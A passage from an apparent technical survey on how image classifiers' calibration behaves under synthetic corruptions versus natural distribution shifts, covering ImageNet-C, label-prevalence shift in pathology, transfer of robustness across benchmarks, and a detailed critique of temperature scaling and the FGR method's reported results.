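Each corruption is applied at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the same test set. Some corruptions are partly random, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. CIFAR-10-C is made the same way from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

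They define a classifier's corruption robustness as its average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\bigl[\,P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\bigr]$$

The picture $x$ and its label $y$ come from the original distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the corruption $c$ changes only the picture. In principle, common corruptions should have more weight than rare ones, but the benchmark's summary score, the mean corruption error, weights all 15 types equally. For each type, it adds up a network's error rates over the five severities and divides by the total for AlexNet, an older network, so that hard corruptions don't dominate. ResNet-50's error rate on clean photographs is 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), but its mean corruption error is 77%, so its advantage is smaller on corrupted pictures. The score is useful for comparing networks, but it does not predict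 how often a network will fail in the field, where the mix of corruptions is different.

### Calibration on corrupted pictures: the 2019 study

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 types of corruption at five severities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, giving 80 corrupted test sets for each. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. The methods they compared for obtaining probabilities included temperature scaling, fitted on clean images; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions over many passes; and a deep ensemble of ten copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights. An ensemble averages the copies' probabilities, so its confidence falls when they disagree. If one copy gives "cat" 0.95 and another gives "dog" 0.95, the average for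 either class is about 0.5.

Accuracy and calibration both worsened as severity rose. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the damaged test sets, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile, median, upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile, median, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7, 12.7, 28.8 | 5.7, 10.2, 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2, 4.9, 18.0 | 3.1, 7.2, 12.9 |
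| Dropout | 2.1, 3.4, 17.4 | 1.7, 4.3, 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1, 3.7, 11.0 | 2.2, 3.2, 5.3 |

The ensemble's advantage over temperature scaling appears when calibration error is high. On CIFAR-10, its lower-quartile error is slightly worse, but its upper-quartile error is 7 points better. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption, so the benefit does not come simply from having more parameters. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

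Temperature scaling can reduce calibration error under shift, although people often cite the study as proof that it fails. A temperature fitted on clean images lowered the median ECE under shift from 12.7% to 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.2% to 7.2% on ImageNet. But it raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3% on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, where Ovadia and colleagues created the shift by randomly replacing the values of categorical features. Ensembles had the best Brier scores on that dataset, but their median ECE of 10.0% was no better than a single network's.

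The study set the pattern for later work, which commonly reports ECE by severity and includes an ensemble for comparison. But its networks are small by present standards, and every shifted picture in its image experiments was an edited copy of a test picture. Its ranking of methods therefore applies to noise, blur and similar damage, and needs a separate check on images from new hospitals or cameras.

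### What a corruption leaves unchanged

The joint distribution of images and labels factors as $P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, where $P(y)$ gives the class frequencies and $P(x\mid y)$ describes what the images of each class look like. A corruption $c$ applies the same kind of damage to every image, turning each pair $(x, y)$ into $(c(x), y)$. The scenes, labels and class frequencies stay the same. A new domain has its own $P_{\text{new}}(y)$ and $P_{\text{new}}(x\mid y)$, and neither has a known formula.

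The probability that matters for calibration is $P(y\mid x)$, the chance of each label given the picture. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, a newer corruption benchmark, describe such tests as covariate shifts, in which $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. That is accurate in the sense that a blurred dog is still labelled "dog". It needs a qualification when the damage destroys information. Suppose heavy blur turns a photograph of a wolf and one of a husky into the same grey smear. Each original had a nearly certain label, but the right probability for the smear is 0.5. In general,

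$$P_c(y\mid x') = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y\mid x)\,\bigm|\,c(x)=x'\bigr],$$

so the right answer for a damaged picture $x'$ averages over all the originals that could have produced it. Li and colleagues set the highest intensity of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess among the 16 classes. A classifier reduced to guessing there would need an average confidence of about 1/16, or 6%, to match its accuracy.

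Corrupted pictures can therefore be harder as well as unfamiliar, like the denser wheat fields in the earlier example. What a corruption does rule out is any effect of different scenes or a different class mix, since each damaged picture has a clean twin. The three natural datasets differ in how much else they change:

| Test data | Appearance of each class | Class frequencies | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
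| ImageNet-C | Changed by a known program | Identical | Identical |
| Camelyon17 | Mainly stain; possibly scanner and patients | Held at 50% tumour | New tissue |
| iWildCam | Background, light, camera angle | Different at each camera | New places |
| FMoW | Buildings and land use change over the years | Similar overall in both periods, but very different in Africa | New locations |

Of these shifts, a change in stain is the most like a synthetic corruption. Suppose that 80% of dark patches at the old hospitals contain tumour. If a new laboratory stains everything more heavily, most of its patches are dark, whether or not they contain tumour, and the share of dark patches that contain tumour falls towards 50%. A classifier that relies on darkness becomes overconfident. Darkening the old patches with a program would have much the same effect.

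No such program could reproduce the change of species at a new camera. If one of two similar cats is common at the training cameras and the other is common at the new one, a dim outline that could be either should get different probabilities at the two places, even if both animals look exactly as they did before. Editing the old photographs leaves the mix of species and each animal's surroundings unchanged, so it cannot create this effect or make an old background clue misleading.

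FMoW shifts over time, because new construction can change how a category looks, and across regions, because the mix of classes differs. For example, a small building is more likely to be a single-unit home in Africa than elsewhere, so a probability that is right on average worldwide can be wrong both in Africa and outside it.

### How a change in class frequencies breaks calibration

Label shift can make a perfectly calibrated classifier wrong without altering the appearance of a single class. Let $\pi_k$ be the frequency of class $k$ in the old data and $\pi'_k$ its frequency in the new data. If the classifier's probabilities are correct for the old data, Bayes' rule gives

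$$p_k = P(y=k\mid x) = \frac{\pi_k\,P(x\mid y=k)}{P(x)}.$$

Dividing by $\pi_k$ leaves a quantity proportional to $P(x\mid y=k)$, which by assumption has not changed. Multiplying by the new frequency and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the correct value for the new data:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\,\pi'_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi'_j/\pi_j}$$

A classifier calibrated on data in which half the patches contain tumour might give a patch a tumour probability of 0.9, or odds of 9:1. If only 5% of the new patches contain tumour, the odds before looking at a patch fall from 1:1 to 1:19. The odds after looking fall to 9:19, or 0.47, which is a probability of 0.47/1.47 = 0.32, but the classifier still outputs 0.9.

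Counting patches gives the same result. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 to whichever class it predicts and is right on 90% of the patches in each class. Here are its results on 2,000 patches:

| | 50% tumour | 5% tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches labelled "tumour" | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Normal patches labelled "tumour" | 100 of 1,000 | 190 of 1,900 |
| Share of "tumour" labels that are right | 90% | 32% |
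| Share of "normal" labels that are right | 90% | 99.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Confidence is 0.9 on every patch and overall accuracy is still 90%, so the ordinary ECE is zero at both prevalences. It does not show that two thirds of the tumour predictions are now false, because overconfidence in those predictions cancels underconfidence in the normal ones. The error rises from zero to about 16% when it is computed separately for the two predicted classes and weighted by the number of patches in each.

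Measurements on real tasks agree with the calculation. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) covers 30 medical image classification tasks in which the development data had equal numbers from each class. The researchers drew test sets with increasingly unequal classes, up to a ratio of 10 to 1, and found that calibration error, computed class by class, generally grew with the imbalance.

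Temperature scaling cannot repair this kind of error. In the example, the tumour logit exceeds the normal one by ln 9, or 2.20. Correcting for the new prevalence means subtracting ln 19, or 2.94, which leaves −0.75 and reverses the prediction. Dividing 2.20 by any temperature leaves it positive, so the tumour probability stays above 0.5. The correction needs a constant for each class and a reasonable estimate of the new class frequencies.

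A change in prevalence also affects more than the reported probability. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a challenge on detecting early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, names three stages at which such a change needs attention: recalibrating the model, choosing the rule that turns a score into a decision, and assessing performance. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the label of the patch in the example should change from "tumour" to "normal". A hospital that considers a missed tumour far worse than a false alarm would still want a pathologist to look at the patch, and needs the correct probability of 0.32 to set its threshold.

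Camelyon17 can't be used to test how a changing class mix affects calibration, because Koh and colleagues balanced its classes at every hospital. They note that tissue slides are typically very unbalanced. A classifier with a low calibration error on the benchmark's patches could therefore still have a large one on whole slides. In iWildCam, both the class mix and the backgrounds change. Adjusting for the new species frequencies would then fix only part of the error, because that adjustment assumes that each species looks the same in the new images.

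### Whether robustness to corruptions carries over

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the networks that cope best with synthetic corruptions also cope best with natural shifts, using 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. Its natural shifts used only unedited pictures, such as those in ImageNetV2, a second test set that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating ImageNet's procedure.

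Better networks tend to do better on every test set, so accuracy on shifted pictures partly reflects accuracy on ordinary ones. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues fitted a line that predicts accuracy under the shift from ordinary accuracy, using 78 networks trained without any special attention to robustness. They call the excess over this prediction effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

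$\text{acc}_1$ is ordinary accuracy, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift, and $\beta$ is the prediction. If networks with 80% accuracy on ImageNet usually reach 70% on the second test set, one that reaches 72% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Several networks had high effective robustness to corruptions but almost none on ImageNetV2. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor, but training on brightness changes or blur did not produce substantial effective robustness on the new datasets. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best network trained this way lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2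 instead of the expected 8.6.

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) evaluated 39 networks from 12 families on 23 robustness measures. Once ImageNet accuracy was known, most of the measures did little to help tell the families apart. The most informative ones used separately collected pictures or video rather than altered ImageNet pictures. The measures were also strongly rank-correlated with one another, which fits the finding of Taori and colleagues, because all of them partly track general accuracy.

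A training method's effect on robustness can even reverse between datasets. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. In a smaller comparison, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) found that three training methods ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. Two of the three had only one training run each in the ImageNet-C comparison, so more runs are needed to establish the difference in ranking.

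Other studies report much higher correlations. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared scores on artificially corrupted scenes with scores on photographs taken at night or in real fog, rain and snow. The correlation was 0.76 on average, and they conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for collecting pictures in bad conditions. The results by type are less reassuring:

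| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog far better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it can represent. The study also correlated raw scores, whereas Taori and colleagues removed the effect of a network's general quality. The real photographs came from regions and scenes similar to those in the training data, with the weather or light changed, so a strong correlation does not show that corruptions can represent a shift to a new set of animals or a different continent.

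The choice of corruptions also matters. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories according to whether training on one also protected against another. Across 21 networks, the accuracy losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they were in the same category and 0.10 if they were not. Robustness to corruptions is therefore several properties, and a benchmark made up mostly of noise and blur counts some of them repeatedly. In test sets of six corruptions, drawing from six categories instead of two raised the correlation with losses on ImageNetV2 from 0.69 to 0.75. The researchers attribute this to natural shifts changing several things at once, such as background, resolution and viewpoint.

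Their correlations are far above 0.24, but they measured the raw drop in accuracy. They say the networks had comparable accuracy on ordinary pictures, but the networks range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large one pretrained on extra data, so some of the agreement may again reflect general quality. The low correlation found by Taori and colleagues is more relevant for choosing between two networks of similar accuracy. All these results concern accuracy or a similar score. They don't show whether calibration carries over from corruptions to natural shifts, because two networks with equal accuracy can have very different confidence.

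### What corruptions are good for

Synthetic corruptions are still useful, and Taori and colleagues did not want their results to end research on them. When a classifier fails at a new camera, the background, the light and the animals have all changed, so we can't tell from the failure alone which change caused it. A synthetic test can change one factor at a time. Djolonga and colleagues built the SI-SCORE dataset for this purpose, varying an object's size, position or rotation separately. Corruptions can also help improve classifiers. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training with added blur improved performance on real blurry photographs.

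Each corrupted picture can be compared with its clean original, which is not possible with pictures from a new hospital. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that acts only on predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8. It classifies two clean pictures of the same class correctly, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6. After corruption, it classifies one correctly at 0.6 and the other wrongly at 0.8. If the picture that started at 0.9 is now correct at 0.6, the system has merely stopped acting on a correct prediction for that picture. If that picture is now wrong at 0.8, the system acts on an error where it used to act on a correct prediction. Accuracy and average confidence are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which clean picture each corrupted one came from.

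Testing corruptions at several severity levels shows where a classifier's confidence starts to diverge from its accuracy, as long as the results are not averaged across levels. *CNS-Bench* (2025) varied contrast over seven levels and found that the ranking of networks changed with the level. Severity levels should also be tied to real conditions. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, measured properties of real photographs taken in rain and snow and accepted a synthetic severity only if it fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. This prevents unrealistically heavy snow but does not reproduce other changes that come with winter, such as different clothing or fewer people.

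Li and colleagues point out that the huge collections of web pictures used to train newer networks already contain noise, blur and compression damage. ImageNet-C may therefore not be a shift at all for these networks, and good calibration on it would show only that they are well calibrated on familiar material. Li and colleagues built a benchmark with six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. These are less likely to appear in the training data, but they are also further from anything a camera trap or microscope produces.

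Wei and colleagues use corruptions for a more modest purpose, deciding which pictures to test physically. They tested 44 classifiers on synthetically corrupted versions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed from a screen or prints. Among the pictures a classifier got right when clean, they selected the 20% with the lowest average probability for the true class under corruption. Under mild conditions, this fifth contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. Selecting by confidence on the clean pictures found 58% and 36%. Assigning the corruption results to other pictures of the same class made the selection worse, so the benefit depended on the individual picture and not just its class. However, rephotographing a picture keeps its scene and label the same, so this is evidence about changes in how a picture is taken, not in what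 it shows.

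## The same methods measured on both kinds of shift

*Gradient Rectification for Robust Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured seven training methods on both kinds of shift. The corrupted images came from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C (a corrupted version of a smaller, 200-class ImageNet), and the natural shifts were Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW. A longer 2026 version, the source of the iWildCam figures for label smoothing quoted earlier, adds more methods, networks and data. Some methods that improve calibration on corrupted images barely improve it on natural shifts, or make it worse. But much of this contrast may come from how the researchers trained the networks and chose the temperature, rather than from the shifts themselves.

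### Frequency-aware gradient rectification

The group's own method, frequency-aware gradient rectification (FGR), is based on the idea that networks rely too much on fine texture. A network may learn to recognise birds by the leafy patterns around them, and these patterns change easily with the light, weather or camera. FGR therefore removes fine detail from a random 5% of the training pictures in each epoch.

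The filter separates brightness from colour and cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to very fine. The filter divides each pattern's coefficient $F$ by a fixed number $Q$, rounds the result and multiplies it by $Q$ again:

$$\hat{F} = Q\cdot\text{round}(F/Q)$$

With $Q = 40$, a coefficient of 130 becomes 120 and a coefficient of 15 becomes 0. Fine patterns usually have small coefficients and large values of $Q$, so most of their coefficients become 0.

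These are also the main steps of JPEG compression, one of the 15 test corruptions, so FGR has some advantage there. JPEG compression makes up only a fifteenth of the average score, but the advantage may extend to blur and pixelation, which also remove fine detail.

Filtering has a side effect: it makes the network underconfident on clean pictures. FGR counters this by computing two gradients at each training step. The main gradient $g_{\text{main}}$ comes from the classification loss on the mixture of filtered and unfiltered pictures. The calibration gradient $g_{\text{cal}}$ comes from a smooth version of ECE on the unfiltered pictures only. If the two point in conflicting directions, so that $g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{cal}} < 0$, FGR removes the conflicting part of the main gradient:

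$$g = g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\|g_{\text{cal}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{cal}}$$

FGR changes the main gradient only when its dot product with the calibration gradient is negative. For example, if $g_{\text{main}} = (1, -2)$ and $g_{\text{cal}} = (1, 1)$, their dot product is −1, so FGR adds half of $g_{\text{cal}}$ to $g_{\text{main}}$ and gets $(1.5, -1.5)$, which is perpendicular to $g_{\text{cal}}$. A small step in this direction leaves the calibration loss roughly unchanged instead of raising it. This protects calibration on familiar images but doesn't guarantee it on shifted ones.

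Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | ECE on clean pictures | ECE on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.2% | 22.6% |
| Filtering only | 11.5% | 9.8% |
| Rectification only | 2.2% | 18.6% |
| Both (FGR) | 0.6% | 7.1% |

Most of the gain on corrupted pictures comes from filtering. Any method that lowers confidence everywhere would produce some gain there but cause underconfidence on clean pictures, and filtering alone does both. The full method, however, has a low ECE on both sets. Temperature scaling did not achieve this for the ordinary network, whose ECE after scaling was 1.1% on clean pictures but still 15.2% on corrupted ones.

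The 7.1% figure may understate FGR's calibration error, though. In a separate test of different batch sizes, FGR had an ECE of 12.2% on CIFAR-10-C with the standard batch size of 128, about the same as some of its competitors. On CIFAR-100-C, the corresponding figures are close, at 9.9% and 10.2%.

### Results on the six test sets

The table gives ECE in percent for three of the seven methods in the 2025 version, before and after temperature scaling. The networks were a ResNet-50 for the corrupted sets and iWildCam, and a DenseNet-121 for Camelyon17 and FMoW.

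| Test set | Ordinary | Ordinary, scaled | Label smoothing | Label smoothing, scaled | FGR | FGR, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 22.6 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 38.3 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 35.5 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 12.2 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| iWildCam | 15.0 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
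| FMoW | 41.9 | 5.7 | 33.6 | 6.9 | 25.1 | 3.8 |

Before scaling, each of the six alternatives to ordinary training had a lower ECE than ordinary training on all six test sets. Methods that restrain confidence during training therefore improved calibration under both kinds of shift.

The methods ranked differently on the two kinds of shift. Label smoothing had the lowest ECE of all seven methods on Tiny-ImageNet-C and the second lowest on CIFAR-100-C, but the highest ECE of the six alternatives on each of the three WILDS datasets. A developer who chose a method by its Tiny-ImageNet-C score would have picked the least helpful alternative for a new hospital, camera or year.

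Scaling removes the advantage of label smoothing on natural shifts. On all three WILDS datasets, ordinary training gave better calibration than label smoothing once both networks were scaled. FGR keeps an advantage after scaling, but it is only 0.6 points on iWildCam, compared with 8.1 points on CIFAR-10-C. Small differences between methods on Camelyon17 mean little, because each figure is an average over three runs and results at the fifth hospital vary a great deal from run to run.

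The shift probably doesn't account for most of the very high ECE on FMoW. The ordinarily trained network had an accuracy of 52.3% on the test images. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 94%. The baseline of Koh and colleagues, a network of the same type, had an accuracy of 59.7% on images from the earlier years. With that accuracy and an average confidence of 94%, a network would have an ECE of about 34% even without the shift. Zhang and colleagues report ECE on unshifted test images for CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet but not for WILDS, so we can't subtract the unshifted ECE from the shifted ECE.

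### What scaling leaves wrong within each class

Temperature scaling looks less successful on natural shifts when the error is computed for each class. The class-wise ECE sorts all pictures by the probability the network gives to one class, compares that probability with how often the class is present, and averages the result over the classes. With 182 classes most probabilities are close to zero, so the score is small and only its relative change is informative. For ordinary training, Zhang and colleagues report:

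| Test set | ECE before and after scaling | Class-wise ECE before and after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 12.2%, 6.2% | 12.6%, 10.6% |
| iWildCam | 15.0%, 3.6% | 0.196%, 0.184% |
| FMoW | 41.9%, 5.7% | 1.42%, 0.69% |

On iWildCam, scaling removed about three quarters of the ordinary ECE but only 6% of the class-wise error. Some of the remainder is noise from rare species, which have too few photographs for a precise estimate. With the focal losses, which give less weight to pictures the network classifies easily, scaling increased the class-wise error.

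Noise cannot explain the result on Camelyon17, which has two classes and tens of thousands of test patches. When a two-class network is overconfident in both classes, its class-wise error and ordinary ECE are about equal, as they are here before scaling. After scaling, the class-wise error is 4.4 points higher, so the network must be overconfident when it predicts one class and underconfident when it predicts the other, at similar levels of confidence. These two errors cancel in the ordinary ECE, as in the earlier example of a change in tumour prevalence, and a single temperature cannot correct both.

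### Why AugMix made the natural shifts worse

AugMix, a training method from 2020, is meant to make networks more robust to corruptions. It applies random chains of edits to copies of a training picture, blends the results with the original, and penalises the network if its predictions for the different versions disagree. The 2026 version of the study includes it:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | FMoW |
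|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.5% | 12.2% | 15.0% | 41.9% |
| AugMix | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.2% | 48.7% |

AugMix halved the ECE on CIFAR-10-C and raised it on all three natural shifts. If these were direct effects on calibration, a method chosen for its results on corrupted images could worsen calibration at a new hospital.

However, AugMix also lost a lot of accuracy on the WILDS datasets, which could by itself explain the higher ECE. ECE rose by 4.8, 7.2 and 6.8 points, and in an overconfident network, accuracy losses of that size would produce those increases even if confidence didn't change. The higher ECE is still a problem for anyone who uses the network, but it doesn't show that AugMix makes networks more confident on unfamiliar images.

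AugMix's accuracy also collapsed on the synthetic corruptions of Tiny-ImageNet-C, where the scenes and labels match those of the clean images and AugMix should do well. The most likely cause is an unsuitable training recipe. Zhang and colleagues used the default settings from the published AugMix code. They trained their iWildCam networks for only 10 epochs, and networks trained on heavily edited images often need longer. Settings that work for small photographs of animals and vehicles may also be wrong for tissue or satellite images.

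AugMix's accuracy on patches from the training hospitals would help to show whether the recipe or the new hospital is at fault. If accuracy is low there too, the recipe is at fault. Random colour changes worked on a variant of Camelyon17, which is another reason to doubt that augmentation is harmful in general. The AugMix result is a reason not to apply a default CIFAR-10 recipe to other data, but it is weak evidence that robustness to corruptions harms calibration under natural shift.

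### Which pictures set the temperature

In the 2026 results, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of ordinarily trained models from 41.9% to 5.7% on FMoW and from 15.0% to 3.6% on iWildCam. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE fell only from 23.5% to 17.2%, and on Tiny-ImageNet-C, scaling made calibration worse. Scaling thus seems to work for new cameras and new years but not for noise and blur. This is odd because a corruption changes fewer things.

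The validation pictures used to choose the temperature may explain this. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues held back 10% of the clean training pictures, so the temperature suited clean pictures, while the test pictures were corrupted. For WILDS, they do not say which split they used. The 2025 version describes a validation set "divided from the original training set", and the 2026 version mentions only "the validation set", but they also say that they followed the official benchmark. WILDS has validation pictures from both the training sources and new sources, and by convention "the validation set" means the pictures from new sources. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021), which kept the benchmark's default settings, follows this convention on iWildCam and FMoW.

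The reported accuracies support the same conclusion. On iWildCam, the networks of Zhang and colleagues were right on about 62% of validation photographs and 75% of test photographs. The baseline of Koh and colleagues was right on 62.7% of validation photographs from new cameras and 82.5% of those from old ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore almost certainly fitted the iWildCam temperature on photographs from new cameras, though not the test cameras. If they followed the same convention for the other datasets, they fitted the Camelyon17 temperature on images from the fourth hospital and the FMoW temperature on images taken between 2013 and 2016.

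In that case, the natural-shift networks had an advantage over the CIFAR networks because labelled images from shifted sources were already available. A fair comparison would fit the CIFAR temperature on corrupted images too, perhaps using corruption types that are absent from the test set.

A second possible explanation is that accuracy falls on the new pictures while confidence stays the same, which makes the network overconfident by the amount of the fall. This could happen even if every temperature came from familiar data. The next table compares the fall in accuracy with the ECE that Zhang and colleagues measured after scaling. They do not report accuracy on familiar sources for the WILDS tasks, so both accuracies for those tasks come from the baselines of Koh and colleagues.

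| Data | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, shifted | Fall in points | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 74.6% | 20.7 | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 51.0% | 27.0 | 14.1% |
| iWildCam | 75.7% | 71.6% | 4.1 | 3.6% |
| FMoW | 59.7% | 53.0% | 6.7 | 5.7% |

Accuracy fell far more on the corrupted images than under the real-world shifts. On FMoW and iWildCam, a temperature fitted on images from the old years or cameras might have left a calibration error of only about 4 to 7 points, close to the measured values. The contrast between the two kinds of shift could therefore come from the choice of validation images, the severity of the corruptions, or both. Fitting two temperatures for each network, one on the old sources and one on the new, would separate the two explanations.

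The iWildCam result also suggests that confidence can follow changes in difficulty. If scaling matched average confidence to accuracy on the validation cameras, confidence there was about 62%. On the test cameras, the ordinarily trained network had an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 3.6% after scaling, so its average confidence must have been between 73.9% and 81.1%, at least 11 points higher without any new fitting. The validation cameras had fewer empty frames, so the rise could occur if the network was rightly more confident about empty frames. This change is fairly benign, because the proportion of easy and hard pictures can change without making the network's confidence wrong on either.

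### When the temperature comes only from familiar pictures

Corruption explains little of the worse calibration on Tiny-ImageNet-C after temperature scaling. For a DenseNet-121 with ordinary training, scaling also raised the ECE on clean Tiny-ImageNet images, from 8.3% to 15.0%. A temperature fitted on clean images should not worsen calibration on other clean images of the same kind. For a ResNet-50, scaling lowered the clean ECE from 13.6% to 2.9%.

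The fitting therefore went wrong for some networks. The clearest example is a ResNet-50 trained with another calibration method, BSCE-GRA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE on Tiny-ImageNet-C from 20.4% to 47.8%, at an accuracy of 23.0%. If the network was overconfident, its average confidence rose from about 43% to 71%, so the chosen temperature was below 1. The network must have looked underconfident on the validation images, as it would if it had been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the result, and such a leak is only one possible cause.

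The 2026 version adds Office-Home, which is a better test of the role of the validation pictures. It contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, including paintings and clip art, and has no official validation set from a new style. After temperature scaling, the ECE was still about 15%, much higher than on iWildCam or FMoW. Office-Home has no added noise or blur, so this result is evidence that scaling can also fail on uncorrupted pictures.

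Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) report a more extreme case in *Expectation Consistency Loss*. They trained networks to read digits from two collections and tested them on a third. The collections were MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives the ECE of three networks before and after scaling. Its last column is for a method that used labels from the test collection.

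| Network and test collection | No correction | Temperature scaling | With labels from the test collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 27.3% | 27.7% | 0.3% |
| DenseNet-40, USPS | 15.7% | 13.1% | 2.5% |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 61.9% | 61.3% | 1.0% |

Temperature scaling hardly helped, although almost all of the error could be corrected with the right labels. The correction in the last column used a calibration loss instead of temperature scaling, so the comparison changes both the method and the data. It also doesn't show whether the corrected network is useful. A network that is overconfident by 62 points has an accuracy of at most 38%, and an ECE of 1% then means only that its confidence is correctly low.

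Dong and colleagues also prove when calibration survives a shift in which each picture's label probabilities stay the same. The pictures given any particular confidence must have the same average chance of being classified correctly in the old and new data, though the pictures themselves can be quite different. A temperature fitted on photographs from old cameras can therefore work for new cameras if photographs given the same confidence, such as 0.8, are about equally hard for both. The digit networks break this condition badly, because they give high confidence to house numbers they misclassify.

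### Other differences between the two groups of tests

The two groups also differ in pretraining and training length. Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet networks from random weights, for 350 and 100 epochs respectively. For the WILDS tasks, they started from ImageNet weights and trained for 10 epochs on iWildCam, 12 on Camelyon17 and 60 on FMoW. Long training tends to make networks overconfident, and pretraining can raise accuracy on new sources. Their Camelyon17 network reached 86.8% accuracy at the fifth hospital, whereas the 2021 baseline, without pretraining, averaged 70.3%. A difference in ECE between CIFAR-10-C and Camelyon17 therefore reflects these choices as well as the type of shift.

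Each score for synthetic corruptions is an average over 15 corruption types and five severities, while the iWildCam score pools photographs from all test cameras. Overconfidence at some cameras can cancel underconfidence at others in the pooled score, and the same can happen across regions on FMoW. Pooling can therefore make natural shifts look easier, and it makes a single temperature more likely to appear successful.

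It is also unclear exactly which images the group used. They report 323,847 images for iWildCam and 470,386 for FMoW, but *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) gives the official totals as 203,029 and 141,696, so no split of the official data could produce the larger numbers. For Camelyon17, the training set has the official size, but the validation set has 69,137 patches, about twice as many as the official set from the fourth hospital. It may also include patches from the training hospitals. On FMoW, the group's accuracy of 52.3% is close to the official baseline of 53.0%, which suggests that the test images were the official ones and the reported counts are wrong. Until someone repeats the experiment from the published code, small differences between these results and other work on the same benchmarks mean little.

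The 2026 version also includes a ViT-Small, a transformer that divides a picture into patches and processes them together. It was better calibrated than the convolutional networks with ordinary training on CIFAR-10-C (an ECE of 5.5% against 23.5%), but worse on the new hospital in Camelyon17 (16.3% against 12.2%). Transformers of this kind do not use batch normalisation, so outdated batch statistics cannot be the only cause of poor calibration on Camelyon17. The good result on CIFAR-10-C may be due to pretraining rather than the network's design, because small transformers usually need pretraining to do well on such a small dataset, and the CIFAR convolutional networks had none.

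### An earlier comparison on the same six test sets

*MaxEnt Loss* (Neo, Winkler and Chen, 2024) had already evaluated its own loss on the same six test sets. The loss combines a focal loss with a penalty that keeps the average and spread of the predicted class numbers close to their values in the training data. With ten equally common classes numbered 0 to 9, for example, the target average is 4.5. The numbering is arbitrary, but changing it would change the penalty, so it is hard to say why the method should work.

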